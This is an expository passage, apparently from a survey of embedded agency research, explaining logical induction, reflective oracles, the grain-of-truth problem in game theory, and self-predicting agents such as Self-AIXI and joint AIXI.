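Suppose 10% of these sentences are true in the long run, and no efficient method of choosing among them, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a selection with a different long-run frequency of true sentences. For efficient reasoners, the sentences then behave like tosses of a biased coin, although nothing about them is random.

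If the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ stayed at 6 cents, a trader could buy a share and wait for the deductive process to settle the digit before buying another. It would never hold more than one unsettled share, so its risk would be limited. The trader's purchases are an efficient selection of sentences, so by assumption 10% of them must pay out in the long run. After a thousand purchases, it would have spent 60 dollars and received about 100, a profit of about 40 dollars.

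To keep its orders continuous, the trader might buy a whole share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and part of a share in between. Similar traders with narrower margins would profit from prices nearer to 10 cents. At 15 cents, a trader that sold shares would gain an average of 5 cents on each. Some trader could make unlimited profits from any gap that kept returning, so the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ must approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles the digit, that sentence's price moves towards zero or a dollar.

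If the digits did have a pattern that an efficient program could detect, the prices would follow it instead. A trader could use the pattern to identify sentences that were more likely to be true, and would profit until the prices reflected the difference.

### What the prices converge to

If the theory behind the deductive process is consistent, the main theorems hold for every logical inductor, whether or not it uses this algorithm.

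By the *convergence* theorem, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, $P_\infty(\varphi)$. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining about 20 cents each time.

By the *limit coherence* theorem, these limits obey all the laws of probability. Every provable sentence has a limit of 1, and every disprovable sentence a limit of 0. If the theory proves that $A$ and $B$ aren't both true, the limit for "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of their limits. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ cost 30 cents each but "$A$ or $B$" costs only 50 cents. A trader could sell the first two for 60 cents and buy the third for 50. The payouts would cancel in every plausible world, so the trader would make 10 cents and could do the same the next day.

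If the theory can neither prove nor disprove a sentence, the sentence's price has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never run out of money, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid out. Simpler sentences stay further from the extremes. If the shortest program that writes out the sentence is $\kappa$ bits long, the limit is at least a constant times $2^{-\kappa}$.

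We can connect the theory with Solomonoff induction by adding symbols to the language that stand for future observations and that the axioms do not constrain. The limiting prices then give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic shows why Gaifman's condition fails. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of "arithmetic is consistent" is below a dollar. But for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols" approaches a dollar. The reasoner comes to trust these bounded claims without ever becoming certain that arithmetic is consistent.

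### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Limits alone don't make a reasoner useful, since it could wait for every proof. The *provability induction* theorem concerns any sequence of provable sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that an efficient program can write down. For every such sequence,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

The price of the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day approaches a dollar, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the sentence to be proved, and make at least 5 cents.

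Suppose a slow planning program always sends delivery number $n$ to aisle 1, 2 or 3, but no proof covers all deliveries at once. We can prove this for any single delivery by running the program. If the proof for delivery $n$ takes $2^n$ days, the thirtieth takes almost three million years. Once $n$ is large enough, a logical inductor will give the claim about delivery $n$ a probability close to 1 by day $n$, long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

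The reasoner also learns how sentences constrain one another. For each delivery, the sum of the prices of "aisle 1", "aisle 2" and "aisle 3" must approach a dollar, even while the reasoner can't tell which aisle is right. If exactly three of seven sentences are always true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about three dollars.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. A logical inductor has a similar property on any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory can prove or disprove. If the $n$th sentence's price on day $n$ is between $a$ and $b$ for infinitely many $n$, and the fraction of true sentences among those converges, then its limit is between $a$ and $b$. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still gets arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The formal statement uses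 a gradual boundary at $a$ and $b$ so that traders can respond continuously to prices.

The condition about convergence is necessary because, without it, even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block has its own very distant digit of pi. The sentences in a block are all true if its digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should assign each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the block of a billion sentences is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the next block is false, the fraction falls to about 10% or less.

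Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster with too many false claims in its 80% group could add claims it knows are true. A stronger theorem rules this out. For any efficient rule that selects infinitely many sentences, even one that looks at the prices, the average difference between price and truth value must converge to zero if it converges at all. It always converges to zero if an efficient program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up.

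### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The prices come from a program, so the reasoner can also price sentences about its own prices. By the *introspection* theorem, it learns to do this accurately. For an efficient sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$ and a range from $a$ to $b$, the price on day $n$ of "$P_n(\varphi_n)$ is between $a$ and $b$" approaches a dollar if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is inside the range by more than a margin that shrinks to zero. It approaches zero if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is outside the range by more than that margin.

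The introspection theorem applies to a program that exists, though only with errors that shrink toward zero as the days pass. By contrast, no computable probabilities can satisfy the reflection principle.

Self-referential sentences don't cause a contradiction. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows. At 70 cents the sentence would be true, so traders would buy it, and at 90 cents it would be false, so they would sell. The price is eventually so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. In the long run, the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps coming back to about 80%, so the price is also a fair estimate.

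### Trust in its future beliefs

A logical inductor's present prices already agree with what it expects its future prices to be. Let $f(n)$ be a later day that is easy to calculate, such as $2n$, and let $E_n$ be the expected value according to the prices on day $n$. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0$$

Once the reasoner has learned the pattern, it won't price a claim at 30 cents while expecting an average price of 60 cents tomorrow.

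The *self-trust* theorem concerns what the reasoner would believe now if it learned what it will believe later. Roughly, if it learned that its future price for a claim will be above 95 cents, it would now give the claim a probability of at least 95%, even if the claim currently seems unlikely. To state this exactly, let $w$ be 0 if the later price is at most $p$, and 1 if the later price is above $p$ by more than a small margin. Between these points, $w$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Let $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

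$$E_n\big[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot w\big] \gtrsim p \cdot E_n[w]$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero.

The threshold must be gradual because unconditional trust would be a mistake. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day $f(n)$ is below 50 cents. If the reasoner learned that this future price would be exactly 50 cents, it should conclude that the sentence is false and disagree with its future self. If it learned only that the price would be extremely close to 50 cents, it should assign the sentence a probability of about 50%. The theorem allows both responses.

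The self-trust theorem avoids the obstacle of Löb's theorem by using expectations instead of proofs and by guaranteeing trust only in the limit. It does not show whether this is enough for an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself.

### What the theorems do not guarantee

None of these theorems gives a date by which the prices must be good. If two price sequences differ on only a finite number of days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. So we could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero for the first million days, and the result would still meet the criterion. The theorems about patterns apply to infinite sequences of claims, so they don't determine the price on any particular day of a single claim, such as the claim that digit number $10^{100}$ of pi is a 7.

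Better analysis can't remove this limit completely. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after its deadline. A provable sentence would eventually yield a proof. The price of any other sentence has a limit below a dollar, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide provability in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no program can calculate such deadlines. This doesn't rule out useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't provide any.

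The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds each day's prices by trying one list after another. With only 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than $10^{100}$ possible lists. Giving the traders stricter time limits, such as $n^2$ steps, would allow faster logical inductors, but these would miss more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues intend the algorithm as an ideal that practical methods might imitate, and compare it to Solomonoff induction. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the algorithm is computable.

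A bounded agent must also decide what to think about. A robot approaching a junction, for example, needs a good answer to one question within a second. The algorithm has no way to focus its computation on that question, and it assigns probabilities to claims but does not choose actions.

### Turning price changes into Bayesian updates

A Bayesian learner changes its beliefs by conditioning on an observation, so we can ask what it believed before the observation and what it would have believed after a different one. Some theories of choice need these answers. Updateless decision theory (UDT), for example, recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before the observation. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to think. Its prices also change from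 day to day as it computes, without an observation to explain the change.

If we treat each day's complete list of prices as the observation, the reasoner has no meaningful belief about which list it will see tomorrow, because a sentence that states the whole list is too long to have a price itself. For example, the reasoner might have prices only for sentences of up to 100 characters, and a sentence stating all those prices would be far longer than that.

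In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat proposes a solution called *Bayesian logical induction*. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the simple laws of probability each day, so that the prices of $A$ and "not $A$", for example, add up to a dollar. It then divides sentences into "small" ones, which the traders trade that day, and "large" ones. If the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, we can set the prices of the large sentences freely without making the market exploitable.

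Eisenstat uses this freedom to give probabilities to sentences about future price lists. Small sentences keep their prices, apart from some rounding that leaves only a finite number of possible lists. If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's list is $Q$, its new probability for a sentence $\varphi$ must be the price in that list, $Q[\varphi]$. Today's price must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

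$$P_n(\varphi) = \sum_{Q} P_n(\text{tomorrow's list is } Q)\; Q[\varphi]$$

For example, suppose the price of a sentence is 30 cents today and will be either 20 or 60 cents tomorrow. The list with the 20-cent price must then have probability 75% and the list with the 60-cent price 25%, since 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. If the price tomorrow is 60 cents, the reasoner has moved from 30 to 60 by conditioning on the new list, as a Bayesian would condition on evidence, even though the change came from computing.

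The requirements are too weak to determine sensible beliefs about the lists. The reasoner could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, because the average would then automatically be correct. It would then have assigned probability zero to any change that did occur. This certainty would also conflict with its prices for small sentences, since a logical inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further rules.

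Demski and colleagues discuss two candidate rules. The first requires the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values, even for quantities that only large sentences can describe. The second, which Martín Soto suggested, requires a reasoner to believe each instance of a general law at least as strongly as the law itself, however long the instance is. They conjecture that some version of these rules would be enough to define a form of UDT for bounded reasoners, but they have not proved it.

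Even if the conjecture is correct, the construction leaves the early beliefs almost as arbitrary as before, because it copies the prices of small sentences from the original logical inductor. Demski and colleagues hope to reduce the harm in another way, by having the agent act as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that benefits it. They do not yet know which conditions on the agent's beliefs would make it do this.

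## Can learners hold accurate beliefs about other learners as powerful as themselves?

A logical inductor can keep its traders from exploiting it because it has more computing time than any of them. Two learners can't both have this advantage over each other, yet each may need accurate beliefs about the other to act well. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the players' best replies when they believe their opponents are using strategies from the class.

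### A regress between two players

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins the round if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they play forever, and player 1 considers only two hypotheses, that player 2 always shows heads and that player 2 always shows tails. After the first round, player 1's best policy is to copy the side player 2 showed last.

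If we add this copying policy to player 2's hypotheses and player 2 comes to believe player 1 follows it, player 2's best policy is to switch sides every round, which player 1 considers impossible. If we then add switching to player 1's hypotheses, player 1 should watch for two rounds to see whether player 2 repeats or switches, and then show the side that fits the pattern. But if player 2 expects this, it should show heads twice and then tails, which player 1's hypotheses don't include either. Each policy we add to one player's hypotheses can give that player a new best response, which we then have to add to the other player's hypotheses.

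Reading each other's source code doesn't solve the players' problem. If each program runs the other to predict it, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on forever. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that no other method of prediction would work for deterministic players, even with unlimited computing power. If player 1 shows heads and player 2 can predict this, player 2 shows tails. But if player 1 can predict that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Giving both players a device that determines which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because the device can't in general predict a player that also has one.

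### When learning leads to equilibrium

Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. But the assumption doesn't explain why a player who is unsure of the others' strategies would play its equilibrium strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Bayesian playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who has usually chosen rock. The Bayesian might well choose paper instead of picking at random.

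In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium without this assumption. In their theorem, players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every action. They maximise their expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, and their beliefs about one another contain a grain of truth. Then, for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability one, they play from some time on almost exactly as they would in an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

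The theorem is useful only if we can find a class that provides the grain of truth. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a small one. Each strategy in it cooperates until a set round or until the other player betrays, and then betrays forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best reply is also one of them, because the player expects betrayal forever once anyone has betrayed, and so only has to decide when to betray if no one has yet.

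*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that this class no longer contains every best reply once "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added. After a betrayal, a player who thinks its opponent may be playing tit for tat could do best by cooperating for two rounds to see whether the opponent cooperates again, and betraying for ever if it doesn't. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive weight.

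Two impossibility results suggested that no rich class would work. John Nachbar proved that, in games such as matching pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
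- Every player has a nearly best reply in the class.

Roughly, the conflict arises because any deterministic strategy for player 2 has an opponent that beats it in every round. By the second condition, that opponent is also in the class, so player 2 would learn to predict it and could then do much better by changing strategy. The original strategy was therefore not close to a best reply.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered a game like matching pennies in which a small random number changes each payoff. A player who maximises expected reward has a reason to choose at random only if two actions have equal value. The random changes make the probability of such a tie zero, so the players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the losing player would change its action and make the other's prediction wrong, so they never learn to predict each other.

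### A device that can answer questions about itself

Both results depend on how players behave when their options are tied. A *reflective oracle* settles ties at random, in a way that keeps every player's beliefs correct. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Each question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability above $p$. For a program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must follow two rules:

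$$\Pr\big(T^O(x)=1\big) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers yes}$$

$$\Pr\big(T^O(x)=1\big) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers no}$$

Here $T^O$ is the program $T$ running with access to $O$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask an oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always say no. But if the oracle always says no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle should always say yes. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

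The odds can also be uneven. If the program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must return yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

A program can find another program's output probability to any accuracy by querying one threshold after another and halving the range each time. It can't determine whether the probability exactly equals a given fraction, which it would have to do to create a contradiction.

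Some programs may run forever without an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle then answers as though the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8. This divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs, so every program gives a complete forecast. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no program can use reflective oracles to determine in general which programs stop.

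### Why reflective oracles exist

It is easy to answer a question about one self-contradictory program, but a reflective oracle has to answer every question about every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this task into a game for a limited set of questions. Each question has a player, whose strategy is the probability of answering "yes". The payoffs make "yes" the better choice if the program's output probability is above the question's threshold, and "no" if it is below. Extra players supply independent copies of the answers for programs that ask the same question more than once. Three questions about programs that consult the oracle at most twice need a game with 15 players. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and at equilibrium the players' answers follow the oracle's rules.

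To handle all questions together, the proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which was also used to show that coherent probabilities exist for self-referential sentences. The proof maps each guess about how often the oracle returns yes to each question, and how often each program outputs 1, to the set of revised guesses consistent with it. The theorem guarantees that some guess belongs to its own set, and such a guess defines a reflective oracle.

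This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a search method in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. At stage $k$, the search assigns each of the first $k$ questions a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs for $k$ steps and rejects the probabilities if they already break a rule. If they pass, the search refines them and adds the next question. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries different earlier probabilities.

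Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of answers never fails. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search returns to it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore eventually stops changing, which makes the oracle limit-computable. It isn't computable, because if it were, a program could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

### From answers to actions

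An agent with an oracle can choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{left}) - u(\text{right}) + 1}{2}$$

where $u$ is the expected reward of each action, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If going left is worth 0.8 and going right 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent goes left. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is best. To choose between more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

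If both players in matching pennies choose this way, the oracle's rules imply that their choices must be in equilibrium. Suppose player 1 showed heads with probability 0.6. Tails would then be strictly better for player 2, who would always show it. But player 1's best reply would be to always show tails too, which contradicts the 0.6. The choices are consistent only if both players show heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game of this kind, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if the oracle is reflective, and that every equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

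If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Nothing in the game favours either side, but one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. With either oracle, each robot predicts the other correctly.

### A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

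A Solomonoff learner with a reflective oracle uses as its hypotheses all programs that read the digits so far and output the next one, with or without consulting the oracle. Every such program is a usable hypothesis because the oracle fills in any missing probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues describe *reflective Solomonoff induction* as a sampling procedure. The predictor draws a program at random according to the prior weights. It keeps the program with a probability equal to the program's chance of producing the digits seen so far, and otherwise draws again. Once it has kept a program, it runs that program to get the next digit. A program with the oracle can carry out every step, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. The forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can produce.

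One such environment is a version of the hostile environment that uses the oracle to find the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Any forecast other than 1/2 is then wrong by more than 1/2. Since the errors must shrink to zero, the predictor must eventually forecast exactly 1/2 every time. It still loses one bit per digit, but the digits approach fair coin tosses, so no other forecaster could do much better.

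This doesn't contradict the proof that no predictor is universal at any level of the hierarchy of incomputable problems. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that adding an oracle that always gives definite answers enlarges the class of hypotheses, but the best mixture over the larger class is again too hard to compute with that oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because its answers can be random.

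### Rules that cover only some digits

A learner can often find a rule for part of what it sees but not for the rest. Suppose every second digit repeats the one before it, and the other digits follow no computable pattern. No computable source produces this sequence, so the usual guarantees don't apply, but we still want a good learner to predict the repeated digits. Theorists call a forecaster that predicts only some of the time a *sleeping expert*.

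Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free digits so that it infinitely often gives the correct repeated digit a probability well below 1. The predictor does learn every computable rule that gives definite predictions if we rescale its probabilities at each step to add up to 1. Kusum leaves open whether it then also learns rules that give only probabilities.

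The reflective predictor learns both kinds. In the proof, Kusum constructs a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's forecast everywhere else. The reflective class contains this hybrid because its programs can query the oracle for the predictor's forecast, but an ordinary hypothesis class might not contain it. The predictor's total loss can exceed the hybrid's by at most $K + C$ bits, where $K$ is the length of the rule's description and $C$ is a constant.

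The predictor and the hybrid make the same forecasts on the free digits, so they lose the same amount there, and the hybrid loses nothing on the repeated digits. If the rule takes 10 bits to describe and the constant is 5, the predictor therefore loses at most 15 bits in total on the repeated digits, even if an adversary chooses all the free digits.

The result extends to rules that give only a range, such as "after two zeros, the probability of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7". If the true source satisfies the rule, the predictor's forecasts approach the range with probability one. Chiang and Wyeth prove a related bound for experts that take turns predicting, each using all the digits so far. The reflective predictor's total loss is at most the experts' combined loss on their own turns, plus the number of bits needed to describe the experts and their timetable, and a constant.

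Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, whatever produces it. If it makes forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 infinitely often, then the proportion of ones among those digits, weighted to count forecasts near the edges of the range less, eventually stays as close as we like to that range. For a logical inductor, the corresponding averages are guaranteed to converge only if feedback arrives in time. A sequence predictor always gets timely feedback because it sees each digit before it forecasts the next.

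### Learners that meet

AIXI may never be able to tell which of two actions is better, but an agent with a reflective oracle can let the oracle break ties. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that for each environment in the reflective class, a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. It proves the same for a Bayesian agent that is uncertain which environment it is in. Reflective AIXI is such an agent, and the class includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs, so each has a grain of truth about the others.

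Wyeth and colleagues use a similar class of strategies to meet the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which they say the 2016 paper had not fully done. Their players know the game, repeat it forever and consider every strategy that a program with the oracle could follow. These players approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about future rounds, they end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to act at random to maximise expected reward. The randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties.

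Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the class fails the third condition, about deterministic versions of random strategies. Consider a strategy that, in round $t$, looks up program number $t$, queries the oracle on whether that program would probably show heads, and does the opposite. Every deterministic program in the class has a round in which it does something this strategy would never do.

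Foster and Young's result also doesn't apply to this class. The class is countable, so it doesn't allow changes to the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also keep two actions exactly tied, because the actions' values depend on how it divides the missing probability of programs that never stop.

Players who don't know the game they are playing can fail to reach an equilibrium even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth a positive probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes two Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each started with a strong belief that it would never be rewarded again if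 it left its routine. Neither tests this belief, so they never reach an equilibrium.

*Thompson sampling* provides the missing exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. Because the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, it tests things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid and learns from the results.

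Suppose every player uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class. For any computable game and any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the others approaches 1 over time. The game need not repeat, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist. Because a limit-computable oracle exists, their strategies can be limit-computable too.

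The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also compares strategies only from the current situation onwards, so a player that has fallen into a trap still counts as playing well if it chooses the best strategy still available. And players may stay wrong about situations that never arise, such as how an opponent would respond to a move they never make.

### Would real learners share an oracle?

Wyeth and colleagues argue that the results help to justify Nash equilibrium, because players reach it by learning. They consider it at least distantly plausible that people's beliefs about one another contain a grain of truth. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do. Because that power is limited, reasoning like "she thinks that I think" has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops.

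Wyeth and colleagues' results require all players to use the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify. If the robots in the aisle had different oracles, one might be certain that both will keep left and the other that both will keep right. They would then block each other, and each robot's hypotheses might not include the other's actual strategy. Even if the robots all ran the same search for an oracle, they might get different answers if they stopped it at different stages. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle is more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also reasonable for one agent that predicts both its own actions and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues apply this idea to an agent called Self-AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues also use it.

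In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski objects that reflective oracles assume a kind of "prophecy", in which computations can get the output of any computation in advance, including their own, and that our universe doesn't seem to allow this. The objection would apply even if all the players shared an oracle. A real agent has to decide whether to trust others, including its later self, without being able to work out in detail what they will do. Trusting someone is easy when we can foresee their every action, so a proof that agents with an oracle can trust one another doesn't solve that problem. Demski considers logical induction more realistic because it describes reasoners that can't run every computation to the end.

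The inventors of reflective oracles made more limited claims for them. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, calls them a useful model but not a complete solution to how a reasoner inside the world should learn about it. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and that real predictors will be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. They present the theory as a step towards understanding how very intelligent systems could reason about each other.

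*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable version of a reflective oracle. It answers accurately only about programs that run for a short enough time, though these programs may consult the same oracle. By the diagonal argument, the oracle must have more computing time than the agents that consult it.

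## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions?

AIXI learns to predict its *percepts* (its observations and rewards), but it works out its own future actions by planning, so it never has to learn what it will do. An embedded agent could instead learn about its own behaviour the way it learns about everything else. One design, Self-AIXI, keeps its beliefs about its own behaviour separate from its beliefs about the environment. Another, joint AIXI, has one set of beliefs about the whole history of actions and percepts. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues consider hypotheses that each describe a whole universe with the agent inside it. When an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are connected, its own choice can be evidence about what other agents will do.

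### Learning what one will do

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, which predicts its percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ of possible policies, which predicts its actions. After a history $h$, it chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h, a')$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a'$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

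Suppose a robot can turn right for a reward of 0.6, or turn left into a corridor that ends at a second junction. There, one turn earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. AIXI would plan both moves and go left. If Self-AIXI expects to choose at random at the second junction, going left has an expected reward of only 0.5, so it goes right. But if it has seen itself make good choices at many other junctions, it might expect to choose correctly here with probability 0.9, and then it goes left.

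Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. Once its self-model has learned this, looking one step beyond the self-model amounts to looking two steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned that too, the agent in effect looks three steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI.

One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, which a reflective oracle can guarantee. Another is, roughly, that an unusual action doesn't leave the agent in situations where its self-model predicts much worse choices than usual. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes meet this condition, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They showed that the prior weights can keep an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead from ever converging to the policy that is best by its own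 beliefs, even when the environment is computable and the agent has a grain of truth. In the corridor example, a robot that was almost certain it would take the wrong turn at the second junction would never go there to find out. An agent that looks further and further ahead over time avoids this problem.

### An echo that joint AIXI can fail to learn

Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to a single sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and predicts the next percept. Adding the action increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

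Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions may follow no pattern that those hypotheses can describe. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether it would still predict its percepts correctly if an adversary chose its actions. They test this with an environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1.

Ordinary AIXI learns the echo whatever actions it takes. Its hypotheses predict only percepts, so the echo hypothesis is never wrong, and that hypothesis's prior weight limits AIXI's total loss. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict actions, so a program that gets every echo right can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

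Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the correct echoes shrinks to zero, so its total loss grows without bound. The result follows from the proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn that every second digit repeats the one before. No program can produce such a sequence. If one could, another program could produce the actions and the echoes together, and joint AIXI would learn to predict them.

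As with the repeated digits, *normalising* the probabilities (rescaling them to add up to 1) solves the problem. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that stop without producing another digit, so its probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give the correct echo a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.01, with the other 0.69 belonging to programs that stop. Normalising raises the probability of the correct echo to 0.3/0.31, or about 0.97. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They think it is unlikely to also learn environments that respond at random, but the question is still open.

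The failure depends on actions chosen to defeat the predictor, but joint AIXI chooses its actions to earn reward. In the echo environment, the percept is the reward, so the best policy is to always choose 1. The resulting sequence is computable, so an agent that followed this policy would learn to predict the echo. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI's choices would produce a sequence on which its predictions fail.

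Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that weights each joint hypothesis only by how well it predicts percepts, given the actions. This mixture learns the echo whatever the actions are, because its probabilities are at least a fixed fraction of AIXI's. But an agent that uses it no longer treats its own past actions as evidence about the world.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues keep that evidence and look for a hypothesis class that contains the agent's own behaviour. In their framework, MUPI (short for "embedded universal predictive intelligence"), each hypothesis is a *universe* that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after every action as well as every percept.

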